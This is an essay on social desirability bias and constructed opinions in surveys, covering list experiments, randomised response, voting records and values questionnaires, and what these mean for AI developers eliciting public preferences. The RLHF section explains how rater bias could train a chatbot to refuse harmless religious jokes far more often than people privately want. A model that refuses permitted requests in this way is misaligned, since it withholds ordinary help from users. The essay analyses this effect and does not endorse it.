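# Social desirability bias in surveys of public values, and what it means for eliciting preferences for AI

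## What a survey answer measures

Social desirability bias is the systematic distortion of survey answers towards what respondents believe makes them look good, to others or to themselves. Psychologists began to measure it in the 1950s, when they noticed that people taking personality tests tended to claim whichever traits sounded best. Survey researchers have since found signs of it in answers about voting, drug use, income and prejudice. A second error arises because people often answer questions they have never thought about, with opinions they form on the spot. AI developers have to account for both errors, because they ask people how systems such as ChatGPT and Claude should behave and use the answers to shape those systems.

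A developer might ask the public in an online survey whether a chatbot should refuse to write a joke about a religion, on a scale from 0 (never refuse) to 100 (always refuse). Suppose a schoolteacher marks 50. This is her stated value, the answer a person gives when asked. But she and her brother trade jokes about their own church, and her real view when she answers is closer to 40. This is her private value, the view she holds whether or not she would admit it.

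Now suppose she spends an afternoon discussing the subject with a dozen strangers. She learns that a flat refusal would also block the mild jokes that clergy tell in sermons, and a Sikh man describes the jokes he heard at school. She might go home thinking that the chatbot should write nearly all such jokes and refuse only those that mock believers for how they look. She would put that view at about 20. This is her considered value, the view she would hold after learning about the issue, thinking it over and discussing it with others.

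The survey records only the 50. More privacy might bring her answer closer to 40, but it would not bring it to 20, because she has not formed that view yet. It is as much a moral question as a technical one which of the three numbers a developer should act on.

### Four steps to an answer

The usual account of how people answer survey questions comes from the 1980s, when cognitive psychologists and survey researchers began to work together. In *Cognitive Sciences and Survey Methods*, the psychologist Roger Tourangeau wrote that a respondent has to understand the question, recall relevant information, make a judgement, and report an answer. In his example, a respondent is asked, "Have you seen a doctor in the past two weeks?" He may take "two weeks" to mean this calendar week and the one before. He may remember two similar visits as one. If he recalls a visit but not its date, he has to judge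 whether it falls inside the period, and people tend to judge emotional events as more recent than they were. He may also leave something out to avoid embarrassment, or invent something to avoid disappointing the interviewer. These steps don't always happen in this order, and some people choose an answer before the interviewer has finished the question.

Questions about attitudes go through the same steps, but more can go wrong at each. The first step in *Cognitive Processes Underlying Context Effects in Attitude Measurement* (Tourangeau and Rasinski, 1988) is deciding what the question is about. The teacher might take the joke question to be about free speech, good manners, the church, or software companies that lecture their customers. Earlier questions can determine which of these she has in mind. In one of their experiments, respondents gave their opinion of the Monetary Control Bill,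 an obscure bill in the US Congress. Of those asked right after a block of questions about inflation, 27.5% favoured the bill, compared with 12.5% of those asked after neutral questions. Some respondents had apparently guessed that the bill was meant to reduce inflation. In a repeat with a different unfamiliar issue, clearer wording made the effect disappear, which is decent evidence that the earlier questions had changed how respondents understood the question rather than affecting a later step.

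After deciding what the question is about, the respondent recalls some of her beliefs and feelings. Tourangeau and Rasinski treat recall as sampling that favours whatever is easiest to bring to mind, which may only be whatever came up most recently. When her beliefs conflict, her answer depends heavily on which ones she recalls. Zaller and Feldman (1992), in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, assume that such conflict is normal. They drop the idea that most people hold opinions as specific as the typical survey question, and suppose that people answer from the ideas at the top of their heads. On that view, a teacher could sincerely give one answer after reading about an attack on a mosque and a different one after a comedy show.

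The respondent then weighs what she has recalled and combines it into a judgement. Here too, the question's context can change the answer. The survey researchers Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser asked Americans whether the United States should let in reporters from Communist countries to send home the news as they saw it. Tourangeau and Rasinski report that about half of respondents said yes when this question came first, and nearly three quarters did when it followed a question on whether a country like Russia should let in American reporters. The earlier question had brought to mind a norm of fair treatment, which respondents then applied.

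In the last step, reporting, the teacher must fit her judgement to the answers on offer, and she may edit it as she does so. People edit to stay consistent with what they have already said and to make a good impression. Making a good impression doesn't always mean choosing the most virtuous option. Tourangeau and Rasinski suggest that someone with moderately pro-choice views on abortion may give a pro-life answer after a run of pro-choice ones, to show the interviewer that she isn't an extremist.

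Answers given without much thought arise mainly in the middle steps, recalling and judging. A respondent who neither knows nor cares much about an issue may recall almost nothing about it, and so build an opinion from superficial cues in the question or the situation. Researchers call the result a constructed preference, or a non-attitude if the respondent had no opinion at all. Social desirability bias arises mainly in the reporting step. *Sensitive questions in surveys* (Tourangeau and Yan, 2007) reviews research on topics such as illicit drugs, abortion and sexual behaviour, and concludes that misreporting is common, depends largely on the situation, and is a more or less motivated process in which respondents edit what they report.

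The two errors are harder to separate than this suggests. In the experiment on Communist reporters, a social norm changed the answers, but respondents may not have been hiding anything. They may have thought of fairness, decided that it applied, and changed their minds. If the change lasted, it is hard to call it an error. Schuman wrote of such cases that "artifacts are in the mind of the beholder." Critics have also said that the four-step account leaves out too much of what goes on between people. Tourangeau (2018), in *The survey response process from a cognitive viewpoint*, still finds it useful but accepts that it neglected the social side of an interview and motivation, including how hard respondents try. A tired respondent, for example, may take the first answer that seems good enough.

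### Where the pull comes from

*The Social Desirability Atlas* (Bursztyn, Haaland and colleagues, 2025) defines the bias more exactly. A respondent has a true attitude y*, gives an answer y, and perceives a norm N. The bias is the systematic gap between y* and y when she expects someone to compare her answer with N. N is her estimate, possibly mistaken, of what a typical member of her reference group thinks one *should* answer, not of what most people would answer. If the teacher believes her colleagues would want the chatbot to refuse, that belief can shift her answer even if they all privately laugh at the jokes.

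Why would she bend to N at all? Bursztyn and colleagues distinguish three sources of the bias.

One is material loss. An honest answer about benefit fraud could lead to prosecution, and an honest answer about politics could lose someone a job. Respondents have some reason to doubt promises of anonymity. The *Atlas* cites work showing that supposedly anonymous worker IDs on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, could reveal who the workers were. It also cites a finding that postcode, gender and date of birth together uniquely identify 87% of the US population. For most people the joke question carries little such risk, though it could be risky in a country with a blasphemy law. The category also covers respondents who tailor their answers in the hope of future benefits or to stay on good terms with the researchers. This may apply to raters, the people AI developers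 pay to rank or score chatbot responses, since many of them want more work.

Another source is social image. The respondent doesn't want the interviewer, or whoever reads the results, to think badly of her. How strongly this affects her answer depends on her stable need for social approval and on the survey's design, the interviewer's characteristics and the interview situation (Krumpal 2011, *Determinants of social desirability bias in sensitive surveys*).

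The remaining source is self-image. Some answers are uncomfortable to give because they conflict with the sort of person the respondent wants to be. The teacher may think of herself as someone who respects other people's faiths, and so feel uncomfortable giving a low number on the scale even if nobody else will see it.

Anonymity cannot remove the whole bias, because it hides the answer only from other people, and the respondent still sees her own. The same limit applies to more elaborate techniques that hide individual answers from the researcher. In *Two-component models of socially desirable responding*, Paulhus (1984) distinguished impression management, in which people try to look good to an audience, from self-deception, in which they believe their own flattering account. He then compared scores on several scales of desirable responding under anonymous and public conditions. The scales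 most closely tied to impression management rose most when answers became public, as one would expect if an audience drives impression management but not self-deception.

*Lies, Damned Lies, and Survey Self-Reports* (Brenner and DeLamater, 2016) proposes that identity explains why people misreport even in mail and web surveys, where there is no interviewer to impress. According to the sociology magazine *Contexts*, 285 students at a US university answered questions about themselves and then sent text messages about their activities for five days. The researchers told a random part of the group that the study was about physical fitness, and they checked reports of exercise against the records of the campus sports facilities. If identity is the explanation, a student who says she works out four times a week may instead be answering whether she is the kind of person who works out. Her answer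 is not an accurate report of her week, but it doesn't seem right to call it a lie.

The definition in the *Atlas* fits self-image less well than it fits the other two sources. N is what the respondent thinks her group expects, while the standard that makes her uncomfortable in private may be her own. The two often coincide because people take many of their ideals from those around them, but they might conflict for a lapsed believer in a devout town.

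### A simple model

Bursztyn and colleagues describe the respondent as trading off the cost of violating the norm against the discomfort of misreporting. A small formula shows what such a trade-off does to answers. It is an illustration with invented numbers, and nobody has estimated it from data. Suppose the respondent picks the answer y that minimises

a(y − y*)² + b(y − N)²

The first term is her discomfort at misstating her view, and the second her discomfort at departing from the norm. The weights a and b say how much each bothers her. Setting the derivative with respect to y to zero gives 2a(y − y*) + 2b(y − N) = 0, and so

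y = (a·y* + b·N)/(a + b)

The teacher's answer is a weighted average of her true view and the norm she perceives. Her true view is 40. If she thinks the norm is 80 and minds misreporting three times as much as departing from the norm, then a = 3 and b = 1. Her answer is y = (3 × 40 + 1 × 80)/4 = 50, the number she marked, which is a quarter of the way from her own view to the norm.

With the same weights, someone whose true view is 80 reports 80, and someone whose true view is 0 reports 20. The further people's views are from the norm, the more they shift their answers, so the survey understates how much people disagree as well as getting the average wrong. It can also show a disagreement that doesn't exist. If everyone in two towns has a private view of 40, but people in the first think the respectable answer is 80 and people in the second think it is 20, the first town reports 50 and the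 second 35. A developer comparing them would see a cultural difference of 15 points in attitudes to religious jokes, when the towns differ only in what people think they are supposed to say.

Anonymity reduces bias by lowering b. Suppose that 0.7 of the teacher's b comes from material cost and social image together, 0.3 comes from self-image, and all of it pulls towards the same norm of 80. A perfectly trusted promise of anonymity removes the 0.7. Her answer then falls to (3 × 40 + 0.3 × 80)/3.3, or about 43.6, which leaves 3.6 points of bias.

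The formula takes y* as given, which is its weakest assumption. If the middle steps of answering matter as much as the experiments on question order suggest, y* can depend on what the respondent happened to recall. If a block of questions about religious hatred came before the joke question, the teacher's view at that moment might be 55 instead of 40. Her answer would then be 61.25, with both errors raising it. Someone who had no view before being asked may have no y* for the answer to depart from.

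### How answers reach an AI model

Human judgements enter chatbot training most directly as ratings. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a developer shows a rater two or more responses to a prompt, and the rater picks the better one or ranks them. The developer trains a separate reward model to predict these choices. The reward model gives each response a score r. In the standard set-up, the probability that a rater prefers response A to response B is 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), which depends only on the difference between the scores. The developer then adjusts the chatbot over many rounds to produce high-scoring responses, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

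The reward model learns from the choices raters make, whatever their reasons. For example, 100 raters might compare a polite refusal with a mild joke about a religion. Suppose 40 privately prefer the refusal, but 60 choose it because refusing looks responsible. A reward model trained on their private preferences would score the refusal about 0.41 below the joke, but one trained on their actual choices scores it about 0.41 above. By changing 20 people's choices, the bias has reversed the sign of the difference, so training now pushes the chatbot towards refusing. The chatbot can end up refusing in well over 60% of such cases, because this training aims for a high score rather than a match with the spread of opinion.

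Developers also use written rules for how a model should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution. People or other AI models judge responses against the rules, and the developer uses those judgements in training. Company staff draft the rules and can draw on surveys of the public. If a survey is biased, the drafters can look at how the question was worded and discount the result, whereas a single biased rating will usually go into the training data without further review.

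### Checking a claim about values

For many survey questions, researchers can find out who misreported by checking each person's answer against a record or measurement. Clinics record doctor's visits, campus gyms record who came in, and height can be measured. *Improving the accuracy of self-reported height and weight in surveys* describes how one might also separate deception from honest error, by establishing whether the person knew the true figure when answering. Bursztyn and colleagues built their review around studies with individual records, and they explain why totals are not enough. If a survey finds fewer tax evaders than the tax office does, it may have reached an unusually honest group of people. Only a record for each respondent shows which of those who deny evading tax are telling the truth.

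There is no record against which to check a respondent's claim that a chatbot should refuse to write a joke about a religion. The *Atlas* lists racial and xenophobic attitudes among the areas where there are signs of social desirability bias but no individual benchmark to measure it against. Behaviour is a poor substitute for a benchmark here, because a log showing that the respondent once asked a chatbot for a joke about bishops would establish only what she wanted that evening. She could consistently think that the same chatbot should refuse other people's requests.

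The researcher wants y*, but the survey supplies only y, and N and the balance between a and b are also unknown. With the weights above, the teacher's answer of 50 would fit a true view of 40. It would equally fit a true view of 50 with no bias, or a true view of 20 if she minds departing from the norm exactly as much as she minds misreporting. Researchers can learn something about N by asking respondents what they think the desirable answer is, although Bursztyn and colleagues point out that replies to that question are open to the same bias. Researchers can also ask different groups the original question in more and less private settings. If the answers differ, the setting has affected them, but the comparison can't establish that the more private answer is the true one, because there is nothing outside the survey to check it against.

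## Voting claims and racial attitudes: measuring what respondents hide

People often claim to have voted when they haven't, and in some countries researchers can check. Norwegian election officials cross each voter off the electoral roll, and Statistics Norway can use national identity numbers to link people in its election surveys to the roll. Kleven (2022), in *The effect of nonresponse and measurement errors on turnout estimates*, made this comparison for 13 general elections between 1969 and 2021. On average, 96% of respondents' answers matched the roll, ranging from 92% in 2001 to 99% in 1969.

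The average is so high partly because most Norwegians vote and so have nothing to hide. According to the register, 13.5% of respondents in the 2021 survey had not voted. About 24% of these non-voters, or 3.2% of all respondents, claimed to have voted. Only 0.6% of the voters said they hadn't.

False claims of voting outnumbered false denials by about six to one, a pattern that random memory errors would not produce. Voters outnumbered non-voters by about six to one, so if both groups had made mistakes at the same rate, there would have been about six false denials for every false claim. Some of the false claims may still be honest mistakes, since a regular voter who skipped one election could easily misremember.

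### False positives and false negatives

Researchers describe such errors with two rates. The false positive rate is the share of people who did not do something but report that they did, and the false negative rate is the share who did it but deny it. For something most people approve of, such as voting, social desirability bias mainly raises the false positive rate. Bursztyn and colleagues put the two rates at 26% and 1% for the Norwegian surveys as a whole. For something people disapprove of, the bias mainly raises the false negative rate.

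The underreporting of tax evasion in Uganda is an extreme case. Markhof, Dietrich and Vincent (2025) asked firms whether they evaded tax and could check the answers. According to Bursztyn and colleagues, 43% of the firms had evaded tax but only 9% said they had. Of the firms that had evaded tax, 85% denied it, and 5% of those that hadn't said they had. In total, 60% of the answers were correct, only slightly more than the 57% that would have been correct if every firm had denied evading tax.

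Bursztyn and colleagues collected comparisons of this kind on crime, economic outcomes, education, health, moral behaviour and voting. Some appear below. Where the record shows 100%, the researchers interviewed only people known to have done what they were asked about.

| Topic | Record | Answers to a direct question |
|---|---|---|
| Social security fraud (face to face) | 100% | 25% |
| Drunk driving in the past year (by phone) | 100% | 54% |
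| Bankruptcy in the past year (by phone) | 100% | 71% |
| Cheating in an online prediction game | 24% | 2% |
| Smoking during pregnancy | 15% | 13% |
| Physical activity | 23 minutes | 49 minutes |
| Completing tertiary education | 37% | 43% |
| Returning money received by mistake | 32% | 65% |

Answers about education were fairly accurate, but answers about crime and cheating were often useless. People who admit fraud can lose money, reputation and self-respect, so it makes sense that answers about crime were less accurate. The last row is the closest to a question about values, because it compares what people said they would do with what they did. Twice as many people said they would return the money as returned any of it. They may have meant it, in which case the survey recorded a sincere ideal that predicted their behaviour poorly.

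### Who takes part, and who is listening

Most of the error in Norwegian turnout estimates comes from non-voters' reluctance to take part in surveys, which more honest answers would not fix. In the sample Statistics Norway drew for its 2017 survey, 79.7% had voted. Among those who responded, about 87% had voted and 89.5% said they had. Non-response therefore added more than 7 points to the estimate, and misreporting added a little over 2. Turnout was 91.8% in the first quarter of the sample to respond, but 67.9% among those who never responded.

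Nonresponse and false claims of voting can also hide differences between groups. *Bias in Self-Reported Voting and How It Distorts Turnout Models* compares a Danish election survey with official data on both respondents and nonrespondents. Together, the two errors concealed a 25-point turnout gap between ethnic Danes and Danes of immigrant heritage, and women's 2.5-point lead over men.

If people misreport to make a good impression, they should do it more with an interviewer than on a web form. Kleven and Bergseteren (2023), in *Ulike innsamlingsmåter i Velgerundersøkelsen 2019*, tested this after Norway's 2019 local elections by randomly assigning people to a phone interview or a web form. Non-voters who claimed to have voted made up 4.2% of all phone respondents and 2.8% of all web respondents. Voters who said they hadn't voted made up 0.3% of each group.

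After Kleven and Bergseteren adjusted for education, age and other differences, the odds that a non-voter admitted not voting were 0.61 times as high by phone as on the web. The 95% confidence interval, 0.36 to 1.03, includes 1, which would mean no difference. Bursztyn and colleagues call the difference in false claims significant, which overstates this evidence.

Answers about attitudes shifted more. On a scale from 0 to 10, phone respondents rated their trust in the municipal council, the national parliament and local politicians 0.7 to 0.9 points higher than web respondents did, again after adjustments. Kleven and Bergseteren think the differences between phone and web arise partly because respondents are polite to the interviewer and partly because people who hear a list of options tend to choose the last one.

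Removing the interviewer doesn't always help. In the social security fraud study in the table, 25% of known offenders interviewed face to face admitted the fraud, compared with 19% of those who answered on a computer. The groups were small (99 and 47 people), so the difference could easily be chance, but there is no sign that answering on a computer made people more honest.

### Racial attitudes

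Researchers who study prejudice have no record like the electoral roll to check answers against, so psychologists tried convincing participants that they could detect false answers. In the bogus pipeline procedure, an experimenter attaches electrodes to a participant and tells her that a machine can read her real attitudes from tiny physical responses. To make this believable, the experimenter has the machine display her answers from an earlier questionnaire, which the research team has secretly copied. She then predicts what the machine will show for each new question. If she believes the machine works, she will expect that hiding a prejudice would make her look dishonest as well as prejudiced.

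Harold Sigall and Richard Page used the procedure in 1971 with white American students, who rated how well traits described either Americans or Black Americans. Students attached to the machine rated Black Americans less favourably than students who filled in ordinary rating scales.

Students in the ordinary condition may have been hiding some of their prejudice, but the machine may also have created a pressure of its own. A student unsure of his views might have expected it to detect prejudice, and so reported more than he felt. The procedure also requires researchers to deceive people one at a time in a laboratory, which makes it impractical for large surveys.

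Researchers can more easily vary how much privacy respondents have. In a US study by Krysan (1998), white respondents gave more negative answers about Black Americans in private on nine of 19 questions. On two others, their private answers were slightly less negative. *The Interdependence of Determinants for the Strength and Direction of Social Desirability* (Stocké, 2007) suggests that respondents may disagree about which answer is respectable.

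His theory says that the bias requires three things at once. The respondent must want approval, somebody must be able to see her answer, and she must think that one answer is more respectable than another. Stocké multiplies the three together:

incentive to misreport = U × w × D

U is the respondent's need for approval, and w is the likelihood that her answer can affect the approval she gets. Both run from 0 to 1. D is how much more respectable she finds a favourable answer than an unfavourable one, from −1 to 1. If any of the three is zero, she has no incentive to misreport. The sign of D determines which way she shifts her answer.

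Stocké tested this in 150 home interviews in a German metropolitan area. Respondents first imagined strangers talking on a train and rated how embarrassing it would be for one of them to voice various opinions about foreigners. Dozens of questions later, they gave their own views on the same topics. The interview software randomly assigned respondents either to be asked these questions aloud by the interviewer or to type their answers without anyone seeing them.

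On average across the ten statements, 43% of respondents thought that the favourable opinion was the more respectable one, but 37% thought that the unfavourable one was. This matters because researchers usually assume that they know which way the bias runs. Among people with a strong need for approval, those who found favourable opinions more respectable gave answers 0.6 points more favourable to an interviewer than in private, on a seven-point scale. Those who thought the opposite gave answers 0.5 points *less* favourable. People who saw no difference in respectability didn't shift at all. (These figures are predictions from a regression model.)

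Because the two shifts nearly cancelled out, the interviewer had almost no effect on the average. A researcher who looked only at averages would have concluded there was no bias. The interviewer also made respondents look more divided, as opposite norms did in the example of the two towns. The gap between the two approval-seeking groups grew from 0.2 points in private to 1.3 in front of an interviewer.

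Asking people what is respectable might itself have made them more guarded. Stocké therefore left those questions out of a second survey, of 106 people, and estimated their beliefs about this from those of similar people in the first. Again, the estimated beliefs predicted answers better when an interviewer asked the questions.

Still, both samples were small, and the theory treats private answers as true, which ignores that people may also shade their answers to protect their self-image. The measure of need for approval is also open to doubt. Stocké cites Pauls and Stemmler (2003), who found that people's scores on a similar scale correlated with how their friends described them, so some people who appear to be flattering themselves may have the good qualities they claim.

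### Hiding the answer in a list

A list experiment lets respondents keep their answers from the researcher. Kuklinski, Cobb and Gilens (1997) used one to study the racial attitudes of white Americans. They read one random group a list of three things that might make people angry, such as a higher petrol tax, and asked how many did, but not which ones. A second group heard the same list plus a fourth item, a Black family moving in next door. They found markedly more prejudice in the South than elsewhere, although ordinary survey questions had suggested that the South was no longer so different.

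Bursztyn and colleagues illustrate the arithmetic with drug use. The control group sees three harmless items: liking coffee, owning a pet and having travelled abroad. The treatment group sees these and a fourth, having used illicit drugs. Suppose that the average count is 1.8 in the control group and 2.3 in the treatment group. Since the groups are random, they should like coffee and own pets equally often, so the extra 0.5 must come from the fourth item:

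share who have used drugs = 2.3 − 1.8 = 0.5, or 50%

This works only if respondents count honestly and the extra item doesn't change their answers to the others. A respondent to whom every item applies also loses her privacy, because a count of four reveals that she has used drugs. Researchers try to avoid this by including items that rarely apply to the same person. Like anonymity, a list doesn't stop people from answering in ways that protect their self-image.

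The price of privacy is precision. People's counts vary mostly because of coffee, pets and travel, and all of that variation adds noise to the estimate. Suppose that the counts have a variance of 1 and each group has 500 people. The standard error, which measures how far the estimate typically strays by chance, is

√(1/500 + 1/500) = 0.063, or 6.3 percentage points

A 95% confidence interval around 50% would therefore run from about 38% to 62%. If researchers instead put a direct question to all 1,000 people and 60% said yes, the standard error would be

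√(0.6 × 0.4/1,000) = 0.015, or 1.5 points

To match that, a list experiment would need about 16,700 people.

Researchers can regain some of the lost precision with a double list. Everyone answers two lists of harmless items, with the sensitive item added to one of them at random. With 1,000 people, the standard error falls to about 4.5 points if the counts on the two lists are unrelated, and further if people with high counts on one list tend to have high counts on the other.

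List experiments are noisy, and they also can't show an AI developer what any one person thinks. A list experiment could estimate how many people privately think a chatbot should refuse to write jokes about a religion, but it couldn't be used to correct an individual rater's choice between two chatbot responses.

### Hiding the answer with a coin

Randomised response uses chance to conceal individual answers. In the version Bursztyn and colleagues describe, each respondent privately tosses a coin. If it lands heads, she truthfully answers whether she has ever used illegal drugs; if it lands tails, she says "yes" regardless. A "yes" therefore reveals little about her, because the coin may have landed tails.

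Suppose that 100 people take part and 20 say "no". About 50 of them tossed heads, and all 20 who said "no" should be among those. The other 30 of the 50 answered "yes" truthfully, so the estimate is 30/50 = 60%. In general, if half of respondents answer truthfully,

share who have used drugs = 1 − (share who say "no")/0.5

With 1,000 people and the same proportions, the standard error is about 2.5 points, compared with 1.5 for a direct question and 6.3 for a list.

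The weakness is that people have to follow an odd instruction. Someone who has never used drugs may not want to say "yes" just because a coin landed tails. If ten of the 50 people who tossed tails said "no" instead, there would be 30 "no" answers and the estimate would fall from 60% to 40%. If nobody in the group had ever used drugs, the same ten refusals would give an estimate of −20%.

John and colleagues (2018) used randomised response to ask people whether they had lied about their current location. About 23% had lied. Direct questioning gave an estimate of 19%, but randomised response gave an impossible −26%. They also found that the procedure made the question seem more sensitive. In experiments by Coutts and Jann (2011), more than 79% of respondents said they had fully understood the instructions, but fewer than 23% trusted the technique to keep their answers completely anonymous.

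The crosswise method removes the awkward forced "yes". Each respondent considers two questions, such as whether she has used illegal drugs and whether her mother's birthday is in January, February or March. She reports only whether her two answers are the same or different. If p is the share who have used drugs and q the share with a birthday in those months, the share s who report "same" is

s = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

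and so

p = (s + q − 1)/(2q − 1)

With q at 25% and s at 65%, the estimate is 20%. Careless answers push this estimate towards 50%. If nobody had used drugs, 75% should say "same". If a tenth of them answered at random, that would drop to 72.5%, and the estimate would be that 5% had used drugs. Höglinger and Diekmann (2017) drew attention to false positives of this kind, which researchers could easily mistake for honest confessions.

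### Testing the techniques against records

For decades, researchers mostly judged these techniques by whether they produced more admissions than a direct question, which they often do. A meta-analysis by Lensvelt-Mulders and colleagues (2005) found that randomised response raised the reported frequency of stigmatised behaviour by 11 points on average.

Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020) pooled thirty years of list experiments. On average, lists gave higher estimates of sensitive behaviours than direct questions, but the implied bias was typically under 10 points, and on some topics it was about zero. A bias that small is often not worth removing with a list. Given the standard errors above, in a survey of 1,000 people an unbiased list is more accurate than a direct question only if the direct question's bias is more than about 6 points.

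A higher estimate also doesn't prove that respondents were more honest, since it may include people who didn't do the thing but misunderstood the task. Only individual records can distinguish honesty from misunderstanding. The list hides each person's answer, but researchers can use records to sort respondents into those who did the thing and those who didn't, then compare average counts with and without the extra item within each group. Among those who didn't, the extra item should add nothing to the average.

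Bursztyn and colleagues know of only two studies that have tested lists this way, and the lists were less accurate in both. One is the study of Ugandan firms, where the researchers also tried randomised response. The error rates in the *Atlas* imply roughly the following results for every 1,000 firms, of which 430 had evaded tax.

| Method | Evaders counted correctly | Honest firms counted as evaders | Total counted as evaders |
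|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 65 | 29 | 93 |
| List experiment | 108 | 91 | 199 |
| Randomised response | 151 | 154 | 304 |

The list gave a total more than twice that of the direct question and closer to the truth, but about 60% of the increase came from honest firms. Randomised response came even closer, though half of the firms it counted as evaders were honest.

The *Atlas* is inconsistent about false positive rates. Its main text gives about 18% for the list and 5% for the direct question, but a footnote defines the rate as a share of all firms reporting evasion, which would make the rates about 46% and 31%. The appendix gives 16% and 5% as shares of the honest firms, which is the usual definition, and these figures fit the survey totals.

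The other test is by Kuhn and Vivyan (2022), who studied voting in the 2017 elections in Britain and New Zealand. In the British sample, 13% had not voted. A direct question gave an estimate of 10% and a list gave 14%. The list came closer because its two kinds of error happened to cancel out. It missed 43% of the non-voters, compared with 27% for the direct question, and counted 8% of voters as non-voters, compared with 2%. In New Zealand, where 6% had not voted, the list's errors did not cancel out, and it gave an estimate of 10%, compared with 4% from the direct question.

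Kuhn and Vivyan's evidence suggests that some respondents gave a reasonable-looking number without really doing the task. This inflates the estimate. Suppose bored respondents always say that about half the items apply to them. They would average 1.5 on a list of three items and 2 on a list of four, and the difference of 0.5 would look like a 50% chance that the sensitive item applies. If a third of respondents did this, a list experiment would produce an estimate of about 17% even if the sensitive item applied to nobody.

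Randomised response has a more mixed record. Among known social security fraudsters, two versions produced admission rates of 43% and 49%, compared with 25% for face-to-face questions. Among people with a criminal conviction, 60% admitted it under randomised response and 58% under direct questioning. Everyone in these samples had committed the offence, so the studies could not test whether the method wrongly counts innocent people as guilty. Höglinger and Jann (2018) could, because they used an online dice game in which only some players cheated. One version of randomised response put the cheating rate at 14% when the true figure was 6%. In a separate group, where 4% had cheated, a direct question produced the correct figure.

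Without the tax data, the Ugandan list experiment would have looked like a success. The same doubt applies to the list experiment on race, because some of the people it counted as angry about a Black neighbour may only have answered carelessly. But carelessness does not easily explain why the estimate was so much higher in the South, unless white Southerners answered much more carelessly than other white Americans.

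## Values questionnaires: do people overrate the values they are meant to hold?

Values questionnaires ask about broad goals such as kindness, freedom and wealth. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who designed some of the most widely used, defines values as desirable goals that hold across situations and guide people's lives. If values are desirable by definition, respondents have a reason to claim them, and researchers have no record of who is actually kind to check the answers against.

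### How researchers ask about values

Schwartz's first questionnaire lists 56 or 57 values, such as social justice, each with a short explanation. Respondents rate each one as a guiding principle in their own lives, from −1 (opposed to my principles) to 7 (of supreme importance). The scale has only one negative step because people rarely reject a value outright.

People with little schooling found this difficult. *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations* (Schwartz, 2003) therefore recommended short portraits for the European Social Survey. One describes a man who wants "a lot of money and expensive things". Respondents rate how much he is like them on a six-point scale from "very much like me" to "not like me at all". The 21 portraits cover ten values, shown below with part of a portrait for each. The ranks come from *Value Hierarchies across Cultures* (Schwartz and Bardi,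 2001), which averaged ratings from the longer questionnaire across 13 countries.

| Value | The person in the portrait | Average rank |
|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | helps the people around him | 1 |
| Self-direction | makes his own decisions | 2= |
| Universalism | wants justice for everybody, even strangers | 2= |
| Security | avoids danger | 4 |
| Conformity | always behaves properly | 5 |
| Achievement | wants people to admire what he does | 6 |
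| Hedonism | looks for every chance to have fun | 7 |
| Stimulation | seeks adventure and takes risks | 8 |
| Tradition | does what his religion requires | 9 |
| Power | wants to be rich and in charge | 10 |

Schwartz and Bardi found nearly the same order of values among teachers in 56 countries and students in 54. People around the world may really care most about kindness and least about money and authority, but they would also produce roughly this ranking if they were trying to look good.

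The World Values Survey, which began in 1981 and has covered more than 100 countries, asks respondents which goal matters most for their country: keeping order, giving people more say in government, fighting rising prices or protecting freedom of speech. Having to choose stops people from rating everything highly. But Schwartz objects that the answers depend on current conditions. He cites Clarke and colleagues (1999), who found that replacing "fighting rising prices" with "creating more jobs" substantially changed how many people counted as materialists, meaning those who put economic and physical security first. The same answer can also express different values. Someone who picks freedom of speech may be tolerant, or may belong to an intolerant fringe group that fears the government.

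### Measuring the need to look good

If some people exaggerate their virtues more than others, researchers could try to measure that tendency and subtract it. The psychologist Allen Edwards, who published a book on the subject in 1957, found that the more desirable a trait seemed to judges, the more often people claimed to have it. He built a scale to measure this tendency, but took its items from a test of psychiatric symptoms, so a low score could mean that someone was either unusually honest or mentally unwell.

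Douglas Crowne and David Marlowe tried to avoid this problem in 1960. They collected 50 statements about conduct that people approve of but rarely live up to, and asked staff and graduate students at Ohio State University to judge which answer to each was desirable. At least 90% of the judges agreed on 47 of the statements, and Crowne and Marlowe kept the 33 that best separated high scorers from low ones. Examples in *Original Elements of Marlowe-Crowne Social Desirability Scale* include "I have never intensely disliked anyone" and a claim to have equally good table manners at home and in restaurants. Respondents mark each statement true or false and get a point for every answer that is desirable but unlikely to be true, although some high scorers may really have the qualities they claim.

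Delroy Paulhus built a 40-item questionnaire, with 20 items measuring impression management and 20 measuring self-deception. One impression management item is "I always obey laws, even if I'm unlikely to get caught." Agreeing that one's first impressions of people usually turn out to be right counts towards self-deception. Respondents answer on a seven-point scale, and only the two most flattering answers score a point.

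Even a perfect measure of the need for approval would be a poor basis for correcting answers. People who want approval can shift their answers in opposite directions, as Stocké's respondents did, so subtracting the same amount from all their answers would make some less accurate.

### Substance or style

When a values questionnaire correlates with a social desirability scale, researchers have usually treated the correlation as contamination, and either removed it statistically or ignored it as too small to matter. Suppose that each extra point on the Marlowe-Crowne scale goes with a benevolence rating 0.05 higher. Two women both rate benevolence at 5 out of 6, but one scores 25 on the scale and the other scores 5. The correction lowers the first woman's rating by one point more than the second's. That makes sense if the first woman was exaggerating. But if she really is the kinder of the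 two, perhaps a nurse who spends her evenings helping her neighbours, the correction wrongly ranks her as less benevolent.

Schwartz, Verkasalo and colleagues (1997), in *Value priorities and social desirability*, tried to find out whether a social desirability scale more often picks up a style of answering or something real, such as a need to get on with others. If it picks up a style of answering, they reasoned, high scorers should rate values in general as more important and copy the priorities of people around them. If it picks up something real, high scorers should favour values that promote social harmony (conformity, security, benevolence and tradition) and care less about hedonism, stimulation, self-direction, achievement and power.

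A group of 207 Israeli adults and another of 131 Finnish social work students completed the Marlowe-Crowne scale and a values questionnaire. Results from both groups supported the prediction about social harmony. There was weak evidence that people who scored high on the Marlowe-Crowne scale rated values in general as more important, and no evidence that they copied the people around them.

Self-direction and tradition are the most informative values to compare, because wanting to help others sounds good under either theory. Self-direction ranks joint second around the world and tradition ninth. If people simply claimed the most popular values, high scorers on the social desirability scale should favour self-direction over tradition, but they tended to favour tradition.

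This is decent evidence against copying, but not against social desirability bias more broadly, because the most respectable answer may not be the most common one. A Finnish student might value her independence as much as her classmates do, yet think it more respectable to tell a researcher that she honours her parents. The two questionnaires also overlap, so their scores would show some correlation even if neither measured dishonesty. The values questionnaire counts politeness as part of conformity and helpfulness as part of benevolence, and the Marlowe-Crowne scale includes items on table manners and helping people in trouble.

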